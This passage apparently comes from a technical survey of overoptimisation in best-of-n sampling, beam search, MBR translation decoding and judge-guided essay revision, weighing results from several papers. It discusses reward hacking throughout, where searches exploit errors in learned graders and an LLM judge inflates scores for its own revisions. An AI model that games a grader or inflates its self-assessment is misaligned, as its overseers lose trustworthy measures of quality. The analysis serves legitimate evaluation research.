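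The rule doesn't give a value for $n$. If $p$ is 0.01 and $M$ is 300,000, the KL budget limits the theory's guaranteed gain up to about 20 samples, while the upper bound doesn't level off until about 16,000. The best $n$ could lie anywhere between the two, even if $p$ were known. The experiment doesn't narrow this range, because its fits concern the height of the peak, not the $n$ where it occurs.

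A developer still has to find the turning point by measuring quality at several values of $n$. Starting low makes sense because the early samples bring most of the gain. According to OpenAI, even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the outputs.

### When the gold score is another learned model

The experiments by Gao and by Aouad show where the proxy disagrees with the gold model, but not where the gold model disagrees with people. This weakness affects any $n$ chosen from their curves. The proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates long or confident answers, the proxy learns to overrate them too. A search that finds more of these answers raises both scores, so it appears to improve quality.

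Gao and colleagues print an example, though they use it to show that scores on a single question are erratic. The question is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the proxy picks "A sponge", which gets a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picks a description of a tornado, which gets −0.34. With 30,000, it picks an answer about potholes, which gets 0.55. The gold model therefore scores the pothole answer above the sponge, although most people would say that the sponge is right and the pothole answer is wrong.

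Shared errors like this can make the safe range of $n$ look much larger than it is. The gold score of the stronger grader in the table peaks at about 1,400 samples. If 0.3 of the gold score gained per unit of $d$ is undeserved, the true gain is $d(0.7 - 0.2d)$, which peaks at about 57 samples. By 1,400 samples, where the gold score is highest, the true gain has fallen by almost a fifth, from 0.61 to 0.50.

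Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Rafailov and colleagues' win rates depend on GPT-4 and so have a similar problem. Human ratings would help, though they also contain errors.

The fall in quality also appears in mathematics, where an answer key can replace the gold model. Cobbe and colleagues observed it on a collection of school problems, and in 2025 Huang and colleagues found it again on the same collection, using several policies and an open reward model called OASST. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can degrade once $n$ passes a critical size, and they use this result to argue for a more pessimistic way of selecting responses.

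The broadest check so far is Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada's *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), which covers mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They sampled 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and scored them all with six reward models from near the top of a recent benchmark. As $n$ grew, the chance that the sample contained a correct answer rose quickly, but the accuracy of best-of-n often rose more slowly, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. The reward models were recent, but the policies in the paper's highlighted results, Pythia-12B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were old.

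Correct responses had higher scores on average, but wrong ones often had the wider spread, the combination that makes extreme scores untrustworthy. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point for normally distributed scores by asking when the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one:

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread of scores for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) responses. For the uneven grader in the earlier example, with a spread of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, the estimate is 1.6 samples. The grader's accuracy peaks at two or three samples, so the estimate is reasonably close for a formula meant for large $n$. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, the estimate rises to about 3,000.

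## Is step-by-step search harder on a grader than best-of-n?

For the same amount of generated text, step-by-step search usually applies much more selection pressure than best-of-n, because it uses the grader after every step instead of once at the end. Most of the texts it compares are unfinished. The extra selection tends to improve accuracy when the budget is small, but in several experiments with large budgets, beam search has done worse than simple sampling. In some cases it seems to have found text that the grader scores too highly, and in others it had discarded every solution that would have worked.

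### How selection adds up

Suppose a solution has ten steps. Best-of-4 writes four complete solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one. A step-by-step search that keeps one partial solution at a time writes four versions of the first step, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats this for each later step. Both methods write forty steps, but the step-by-step search makes ten choices instead of one. By the formula for best-of-n, each choice among four can add as much as 0.64 nats of KL divergence from the policy, or 6.4 nats over the whole solution. Best-of-n would need about 1,600 samples to reach that divergence.

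Step-by-step search can also raise the probability of rare texts much more than best-of-n can. Best-of-4 makes a given solution at most four times as likely as under the policy. A search that chooses among four candidates at each of ten steps can multiply its probability by up to $4^{10}$, or about a million. If a grader scores some odd feature highly, four complete samples would almost never include a solution with that feature in every step, but a search can build one step by step.

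Small errors can add up in the same way. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens, a, b and c, which the policy picks equally often. A text is correct if it contains no c. The grader's score is the exact chance of a correct text, except that it is slightly too high for any text ending in a. A decoder samples each token in proportion to the policy's probability times the grader's score.

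With an error of 10%, the decoder writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 100 tokens, that is about two extra a's, too few to notice. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it is 238 extra, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 50. The decoder's long texts can therefore almost always be told apart from the texts it should produce, even though the error in any one score never exceeds 10%. With the same error, a beam search that keeps one text would write only a's from the start. This text is still correct, so in this example the error reduces variety but not correctness.

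Beam search can't return to a discarded branch, so a good branch also has to survive every selection. With a 95% chance each time, it survives ten selections 60% of the time and thirty selections 21% of the time. Best-of-n selects only once, after all the solutions are complete. Monte Carlo tree search is less exposed to this risk than beam search because it can go back to a neglected branch until it commits to a token.

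### Exploitation and lost coverage

Accuracy can fall as a search gets wider either through exploitation, where the search finds text the grader overrates, or through lost coverage, where it prunes every path that would have succeeded. People often attribute the drop to reward hacking, which describes only the first case.

Suppose opening A leads to the right answer 60% of the time and opening B 10% of the time, and the search can keep only one of them. If the grader scores A correctly at 0.6 but gives B 0.9, the search keeps B because the grader overrates it, which is exploitation. If the grader instead scores B correctly at 0.1 but gives A only 0.05, the search loses the better opening because the grader underrates it, which is an error but not exploitation.

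A beam wide enough to keep both openings corrects for underrating A, because A's completions can then be graded as finished solutions. It helps little with overrating B if the grader also overrates B's completions, because one of them will probably be selected at the end.

With an answer key, an experimenter can check all the solutions left at the end of a search. If none is correct, the search has lost coverage. If some are correct but the search returns a wrong one, the grader has ranked a wrong solution above a right one. Grading errors can also cause the loss of coverage, because overrated branches can crowd good ones out of the beam. To check for this, the experimenter has to complete the surviving branches many times and compare their success rates with the grader's scores.

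### Beam search on competition mathematics

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The policy was a version of PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old.

They first tried a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a public set of human step labels, and found that even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 wrote the solutions in that dataset, while PaLM 2 wrote theirs. So they trained their own grader on estimates of how often their policy reached the right answer from each step. They call it a process reward model, but it works like a value model for that policy.

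In their beam search with a width of 4, the policy writes $N$ candidate steps, the search keeps the best quarter, and the policy writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete or the search reaches 40 rounds. Beam search and best-of-$N$ both end with $N$ complete solutions and choose the answer by the same vote, weighted by the grader's scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of selecting among partial solutions.

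Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets. As the budget rose towards 256, its lead shrank, and it often fell below best-of-n. Snell and colleagues split the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

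Snell and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much room the search has to improve the answers. On an easy problem, the grader can mostly recognise correct work already, so stronger selection mainly amplifies any irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On a harder problem, the policy seldom finds the right answer unaided, so the grader's guidance helps more than its errors hurt.

That is plausible, but the final vote could also explain the result. On an easy problem, most independent samples reach the right answer, so they can outvote a few wrong ones that the grader scores too highly. The final solutions of a beam search often grow from the same few early steps and share the same mistakes, which makes voting less effective at correcting them. The accuracy figures don't distinguish this loss of variety from exploitation of the grader.

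The solutions themselves are better evidence of exploitation. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were far too short, with only one or two steps. Both kinds could plausibly score well because the search used the grader's score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. A step that repeats an earlier conclusion contains little that could be wrong, and a two-step solution has little for the grader to mark down. Snell and colleagues present these as examples, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy they account for.

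The team also tested a look-ahead search, which continues each candidate for up to three more steps before scoring it. This should help if the grader is more accurate later in a solution, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same compute budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the stronger search exploiting the grader, and also mention the extra compute. With three steps of look-ahead, each candidate takes four times as much compute, so the search can consider only a quarter as many, which alone could explain the poor result.

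Choosing the method by problem difficulty worked better than using either one throughout. With 16 samples per problem, this mixed strategy nearly matched best-of-64. However, the difficulty estimates came from 2,048 samples per problem, and the comparison does not count those samples.

### When the search prunes every right answer

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage directly, counting a problem as solved if any of the final solutions was correct. The grader never had to choose the answer. Their results can therefore show that a search pruned the right solutions, but not that the grader scored a wrong final solution above a right one, which would be closer to reward hacking in the strict sense.

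They used two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on MATH and on GSM8K, an easier set of school problems. One grader was a value model that predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. The other was a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of automatically produced step labels that the team describes as noisy and incomplete.

On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model had a solve rate over 20 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling when each produced one final solution. By 16 solutions, the search had fallen behind repeated sampling, and by 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at 4 solutions. At 32, search trailed by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model.

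Comparing the methods by number of finished solutions favors the search. It wrote eight candidates for each step of every solution it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as sampling did. Its early 20-point lead is over a single sampled attempt, though sampling could have produced about eight attempts with the same amount of text. At 32 solutions, the search did worse than sampling even though it generated far more text.

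The table shows the search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in points of coverage. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. For each row marked "unfamiliar", Yu and colleagues left the row's level out of the training data.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
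| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The value model's deficit at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty and is larger still on unfamiliar problems. The process reward model's trend is less regular. Its deficit is already over 40 points at level 3 and hardly changes when the level 5 problems are unfamiliar.

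This is compatible with Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search helped most on fairly hard problems, because they measured the accuracy of one final answer, and a search can raise accuracy while it lowers coverage. Suppose that on each of two problems, 2 of 32 ordinary samples are correct. Coverage is 100%, but a vote will probably get both problems wrong. If a search instead produces 20 correct solutions to one problem and none to the other, coverage falls to 50%, but the vote gets one problem right. So a 20-point deficit in coverage doesn't imply a 20-point deficit in accuracy for a user who sees only one answer.

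Coverage matters directly when every candidate can be checked reliably, as with a proof checker in formal mathematics. In that setting, a search that drops its last correct path fails to solve the problem.

### How much of this is the grader's fault?

Yu and colleagues also examined why searches failed when they used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed every candidate 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. They blamed a failure on selection if the search discarded all the valid candidates at some step. They attributed between 77% and 89% of failures to selection, depending on the generator and the problems. In the rest, the policy had produced no valid candidate at some step. They analyzed only the value model but expect similar results for the process reward model.

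These percentages probably overstate the grader's share. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, every step gets 1,024 attempts at the problem. If each completion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate will look valid by luck. If the search then drops that candidate, the loss counts against the grader, even though the candidate was no better than the rest.

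Yu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates for the opening step, up to 256. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid opening, but the share of problems for which the search kept a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping more openings narrowed the gap between these two shares, though it was still large when the search kept 16.

The cases where selection got worse are the closest this study comes to showing exploitation. Normally distributed errors of equal spread can't cause such a fall if valid openings score higher on average, so the highest scores probably went disproportionately to invalid ones. Similarly, in the full searches, writing more candidates at each step while keeping eight didn't improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

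### Which score guided the search?

More recent results appear to conflict because the searches maximised different things. Dalal and colleagues, whose formula for the largest useful pool depends on how noisy the grader is, ran the same beam search with two scores, one from a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd and the other the text's perplexity under the policy. They used 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At a width of 4, the search kept four texts and wrote four continuations of each.

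| Policy | Process reward model: one sample → width 4 | Perplexity: one sample → width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% → 75.1% | 71.3% → 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% → 65.4% | 59.7% → 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% → 51.2% | 42.4% → 38.5% |

The process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, while perplexity did not improve accuracy for one policy and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. These losses are less certain than they look in the table, since Llama's 54.3%, for example, has a standard error of 3.4 points. But all three policies did better with the process reward model, even though its training data was mathematical and most of the subjects were not.

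The experiment compares beam search with a single sample, not with best-of-n, while the search at width 4 generates 16 candidates for each step. Best-of-16 with the same process reward model might have gained as much or more. The widths were also small, because width 4 already took about a week on one GPU for each subject and random seed. Yu and colleagues' searches were ahead at small sizes too, so the gains here are weak evidence of how a width of 32 would perform.

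Dalal and colleagues examined 25 cases in which Mistral answered a biology question correctly with a single sample but wrongly with a perplexity-guided search. The wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score, which they take as evidence that the search prefers solutions that look better but are worse. However, a search that picks the best of many candidates at every step will nearly always finish with a better score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right. It would be more useful to compare the scores of the search's wrong solutions with those of its correct ones.

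They also found that the top two candidates scored within 0.1 of each other in 44% of the 2,770 selections they logged for this subject. In one, the search chose a wrong answer over the right one by a margin of 0.009. Such small margins suggest the score was a poor guide, though a near-tie is harmless when both candidates are right or both are wrong.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also report that wider beams don't help. They tested newer and much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two texts. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy stayed flat or declined.

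Their tables also let us compare beam search, using a beam of eight, with a simple majority vote among eight samples. The vote scored higher in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and test with results for both, tied in 2 and scored lower in 2. The largest gap was on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen3-235B got 83.3% with the vote and 33.3% with beam search.

But this beam search kept the partial texts with the highest probability under the policy and used no learned grader, so the result isn't evidence of reward hacking. Like the perplexity results, it shows that the most probable reasoning often isn't the most accurate, which is a good reason not to use probability in place of a grader. We can't infer from it how a good process reward model would behave at the same beam widths.

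### When the policy's probabilities contain a learned reward

A policy's probabilities can act as a learned grader if preference training has shaped them. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Training makes some responses more likely than they were under the reference policy and others less likely, so the probabilities contain an implicit reward.

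For a policy $\pi$ that is exactly optimal for some token-level reward $r_t$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the KL penalty, the log probabilities of $K$ tokens add up to

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \big[ r_t + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) \big] + V(s_{K+1}) - V(s_1)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of the text $s$ under that optimal policy. All the candidates start from the same prompt, so they share the same $V(s_1)$ and it doesn't affect their order. Ranking partial texts by probability under $\pi$ is then the same as ranking them by a combination of learned reward so far, probability under the reference policy, and forecast future reward. Ordinary beam search over such a policy is therefore a value-guided search and needs no extra model.

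Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people preferred in the dataset. Using five beams instead of one raised the policy's win rate by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer.

A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same kind of data benefited from a narrower range of beam counts. Two beams raised its win rate and slightly shortened its summaries, while five and seven beams lowered the win rate and lengthened them. Larger beam counts didn't fit in the GPU's memory. The argument from the formula also applies less exactly to this model, since PPO only approximates the optimal policy.

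Rafailov and colleagues interpret the growing length as a sign of overoptimisation. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so a falling win rate for longer summaries is fairly convincing evidence that they got worse. Why they got longer is less certain. Each extra token can only lower a text's total probability, so a plain search for the most probable text favours short texts. Many beam-search programs correct for this by dividing the total log probability by the length, which can favour long, repetitive text whose later tokens are easy to predict. This correction could explain some of the extra length, and errors in the learned reward could explain the rest.

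### Failure with an exact value function

Even a perfect value model can lead beam search to discard the best branch. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the policy writes a string of zeros and ones, each equally likely. For a string of 20 digits, the rewards are as follows:

- If the string starts with 1, the reward is 1/512, whatever comes next.
- If it starts with 0 and its last ten digits are all 0, the reward is 1.
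- Otherwise, the reward is 0.

The best strings start with 0, but the policy rarely completes one. Its chance of writing ten zeros at the end is 1 in 1,024, so the expected reward after an opening 0 is 1/1,024. After an opening 1 it is 1/512, twice as much. The second through tenth digits don't affect the reward, so these expected values don't change until the eleventh.

A beam search that uses the exact values therefore ranks every string starting with 1 above every string starting with 0. By the tenth digit, there are 512 possible strings starting with 1. If the beam holds 512 strings or fewer, these fill it, and the search loses every path to the reward of 1 and ends with 1/512. If it had kept a single string starting with 0, the values would have guided it easily from there, because each correct zero in the second half doubles the expected reward.

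Best-of-n can succeed here, though it is less efficient than a well-guided search. One sample in 2,048 earns the full reward, so the best of 512 samples earns it about 22% of the time, while beam search with a width of 512 never does. Sampling strings in proportion to their probability times their reward does better, with an average reward of at least 1/3. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that beam search beats this kind of sampling in other cases.

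The search fails in this example because the values are averages over unguided completions. The reward and the value model contain no errors for the search to exploit. If each value were instead the score of the best possible completion, the opening 0 would have a value of 1, and even a beam of one would find the full reward.

Something similar could happen in mathematics if the policy almost always fails with one approach to a problem when working alone, but can easily complete it with guidance. An accurate value model would give that approach a low score, so the search would prune it, and this would count as the grader's mistake in an analysis like Yu and colleagues'. Training the value model on more of the same data wouldn't help, because it already predicts correctly how often the policy succeeds without guidance.

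## What do people find when a learned metric or judge has chosen the text?

People usually prefer text chosen by a learned grader to an ordinary sample, but the improvement tends to be smaller than the grader's score suggests. Raters found this for sentiment when they compared PPO-MCTS with sampling. Machine translation has much more evidence of this kind because the field holds a yearly competition with human ratings and has spent years building learned metrics that imitate those ratings. Human checks on language-model judges are rarer. In one, a judge's scores stayed high over repeated revisions of an essay while human ratings fell in the last round.

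### Two ways to choose a translation

The metrics BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Neural metrics such as COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are models trained on human ratings, so they can give a high score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

A decoder has no reference translation, so it can instead use a quality-estimation metric, which scores a translation against the source text alone. Translation researchers usually call this kind of best-of-n selection "reranking".

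The other solution is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses the candidates as references for one another. If $M(x, y_i, y_j)$ is the metric's score for candidate $y_i$ when $y_j$ serves as the reference for source $x$, the decoder returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} M(x, y_i, y_j)$$

Suppose the candidates are "The bank closed at noon", "The bank shut at midday" and "The riverbank closed at noon". A neural metric might give the first two a similarity of 0.9, the first and third 0.6, and the last two 0.4. The sentences' average similarities to the other candidates are then 0.75, 0.65 and 0.5, so the decoder returns the first. A metric that counts shared words would also rank the first sentence highest, but it would put the riverbank sentence second because four of its five words match the winner's.

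Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gives some protection against a single outlier, since a translation must agree with many others to be chosen, but not against a feature that raises a candidate's score whatever the reference is. It also takes much more computation than reranking by quality estimation. With 128 candidates, reranking needs 128 quality estimates, while MBR needs 16,256 pairwise scores.

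### Other metrics overrate the chosen text too

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared metric scores with human ratings of translations that a decoder had chosen from 128 candidates. One person rated each translation. Compared with the human ratings, neural metrics overrated translations chosen with them. They also overrated translations chosen with a different neural metric, so scoring the output with a second metric didn't solve the problem. Choosing with several metrics together helped, and people rated the resulting translations higher than those chosen with one metric.

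Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the problem metric interference and suggest a reason for its spread. Developers train most neural metrics on similar data with similar architectures, so the metrics probably share mistakes. The team used a 7-billion-parameter translation model to translate from English into Chinese, with 20 candidates for each source text:

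| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Each neural metric gives its highest score to the text it chose. In one of the four language directions, COMET and BLEURT each score the other's choices slightly below greedy decoding, though in the other three all the neural metrics show an improvement. For ordinary systems, a lead of more than one COMET point implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is too high when COMET has chosen the text.

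The averages obscure differences between sentences. When MBR replaced greedy decoding, COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, but for roughly a third, COMET rose and chrF fell. Translations in that third could be good but unusually worded, or bad but overrated by COMET, and we can't tell which from the automatic scores in the table.

Human ratings from WMT24, the 2024 edition of the yearly competition, suggest that overrating is at least part of it. One entry, Tower-v2, used COMET for MBR decoding. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores one translation at a time. They again found that COMET gave Tower-v2 a larger advantage than its human scores justified, relative to GPT-4's translations.

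Pombal and colleagues tested whether metrics that played no part in the search rank Tower-v2 more accurately than COMET, which did. They measured how closely a metric's ranking of two systems, and its confidence in that ranking, match the human results. On pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, COMET scored 82.8%. Three other neural metrics scored between 82.0% and 82.2%, so switching to one of them would not have helped. chrF, the metric least like COMET, scored 59.6%. A check on a search needs to make different mistakes from the grader and also measure quality well, and chrF meets only the first requirement.

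### Translation quality with 1,024 candidates

These results don't imply that a wide search makes translations worse. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and chose among them with a small quality-estimation metric. Four bilingual annotators then marked errors in 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model size and gave each translation an overall score.

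| Model size | Human score, 1 sample | Human score, best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Human reference translations scored 73.5. All five models improved by much more than one would expect if the search had mainly found the metric's mistakes. The weaker models gained most, probably because their samples varied more, so choosing among them helped more.

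The size of the gains depends partly on the baseline. The single sample was drawn at random at a temperature of 1.0, where a small model sometimes writes a poor translation by chance. Greedy decoding might have recovered some of the gain while generating only one translation, but the human evaluation didn't include it. Tan and colleagues also say that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently outperform larger ones with a single sample. Their figures support this for the next size up, but the 3-billion-parameter model still scored below single samples from the two largest models.

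The string-matching metrics, BLEU and chrF, rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly, while the neural metrics rose throughout. The human scores show that BLEU and chrF underestimated the total gain, since these two metrics never ranked a small model above a larger one. The annotators saw only outputs from the two ends of the range, 1 and 1,024 candidates, so quality may have peaked in between, and the slight decline after 32 may have been real.

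For Icelandic, a language with much less training data, the string-matching metrics seem to have been accurate. BLEU and chrF fell substantially for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the models often mixed in words from irrelevant languages such as Chinese. Neither the quality-estimation metric nor the neural metrics used for evaluation penalised this, even though the evaluation metrics used a human reference. In one example, the quality estimate rises from 0.298 for a single sample to 0.311 for the best of four, although both translations are largely gibberish.

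Nobody rated the Icelandic translations, but Chinese words in an Icelandic sentence are plainly a mistake. The same grader and search procedure gave large gains in Japanese and visible damage in Icelandic, probably because the Icelandic samples contained few good translations and the metric had less basis for recognising them. Testing the search only in Japanese would not have revealed this problem.

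### What translation ratings measure

A human rating also depends on what the rater attends to. Translation researchers distinguish adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source) from fluency (whether it reads naturally). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), a study of the trade-off between the two, finds that the competition's standard test of metrics favours adequacy. Metrics that favour adequacy rank higher in the test, so developers who use it to improve their metrics make them favour adequacy too. CometKiwi 22 XXL, a large quality-estimation metric, leans considerably towards adequacy.

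A search with such a metric would probably give up some fluency for small gains in adequacy. Leblond and colleagues saw something similar in 2021, when more search against a score that compared the translation with its source made the output less natural. Whether people would count this as damage depends on the use. They may accept stiff wording in a contract if the translation preserves every condition, but probably not in a novel.

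When the competition's organisers released the automatic ranking for 2025, they warned that it might favour systems that used quality estimation or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The following year, one team compared candidates in pairs instead of giving each an absolute score. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes this round-robin vote and reports a much higher correlation with human judgements than standard methods achieve. The result is encouraging, but a high correlation over all candidates doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked candidate is a good one.

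### Revising an essay with a judge's feedback

A language-model judge can also influence a text by telling the writer what to change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used the same model as both judge and author. It scored a college application essay from 1 to 10, suggested improvements and then rewrote the essay, repeating this cycle five times. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since superseded.

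The team started from 23 essays written by people and revised each one under four settings, which gave 92 sequences of drafts per model. They recruited 23 native English speakers who had studied or taught humanities as annotators. Three annotators scored each essay with the same rubric as the judge, and no annotator saw two drafts from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the annotators did. In the last round the human scores fell, while the judge's scores levelled off near their peak. The judge and the annotators agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or declined in the last few revisions. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human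 scores were still rising at the end.

Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge score each draft without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The judge inflated its scores when it had also seen the previous drafts and its own advice, so the essays alone do not explain the inflation.

The team's preferred explanation is that author and judge, being the same model, drift towards an essay that both misjudge. That fits poorly with the results from the second judge, which was also the same model but did not misjudge the essays. A simpler possibility is that a judge gives credit for changes it asked for, whether or not they improve the essay, but this doesn't explain all the results either. The gap between judge and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, either one or three. When one saw a single round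 and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though the judge could still see some of its own advice. With only 23 essays in each setting, however, the study could easily have missed a real gap.

Unlike best-of-n, self-revision has no pool of candidates, and the loop keeps the latest draft even if it is worse. The optimization pressure comes from the feedback, which can lead the author model to produce text it would almost never have written by itself. The limit on how much best-of-n can raise a text's probability doesn't apply to self-revision.

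### Judges with a rubric for every question

A more recent study, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), had much better results. It tested judges on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions that have no single correct answer. Each question has its own rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should or shouldn't do. The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. To measure success, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on each rubric item, and the tables give the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

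For best-of-n, the judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, using the question and the rubric. The chosen answer beat a single sample in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and $n$. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40.

If scores were normally distributed and the judge were equally reliable at every level of quality, the gain from 40 samples would be 2.1 times the gain from 4, which is the ratio of the expected maximums. The actual ratio is 2.2, so there is no sign that the judge became less reliable near the top. But 40 samples is a modest amount of selection (2.7 nats). With Cobbe and colleagues' early verifier, results kept improving until about 400 samples.

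In the revision test, the judge first used the rubric to pick one to three items from a list of eight general hints, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. A separate call to the judge, without the rubric, turned these hints into specific feedback, and the policy rewrote its answer once. The average score improved in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a second revision, but the result is consistent with the essay study, where most of the human-rated improvement came from the first.

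Beam search gave mixed results. At each step, the policy generated several candidates for the next line of an answer, and the judge estimated how likely each partial answer was to lead to a good final answer. The table shows results for three budgets. "20, keep 5" means that the search generated twenty continuations per step and kept five.

| Policy and subject | Single sample | Judge | 4, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
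|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| | | Qwen3-30B | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
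| | | Qwen3-30B | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Wider beams improved results in every row of the table, unlike in most of the mathematics experiments, but the widest beam was still small. On science questions, Llama never did better with beam search than with a single sample. With the smallest budget and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it scored 14.6 points lower.

That loss is surprising, because picking one of the four continuations at random each time should have given results close to ordinary sampling. The judge may have given higher scores to worse openings. Or the procedure may be at fault, because it stops after 30 lines and treats an unfinished answer as final, which would most affect a model that writes long answers with many line breaks. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these two possible causes.

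### How independent is the rubric score?

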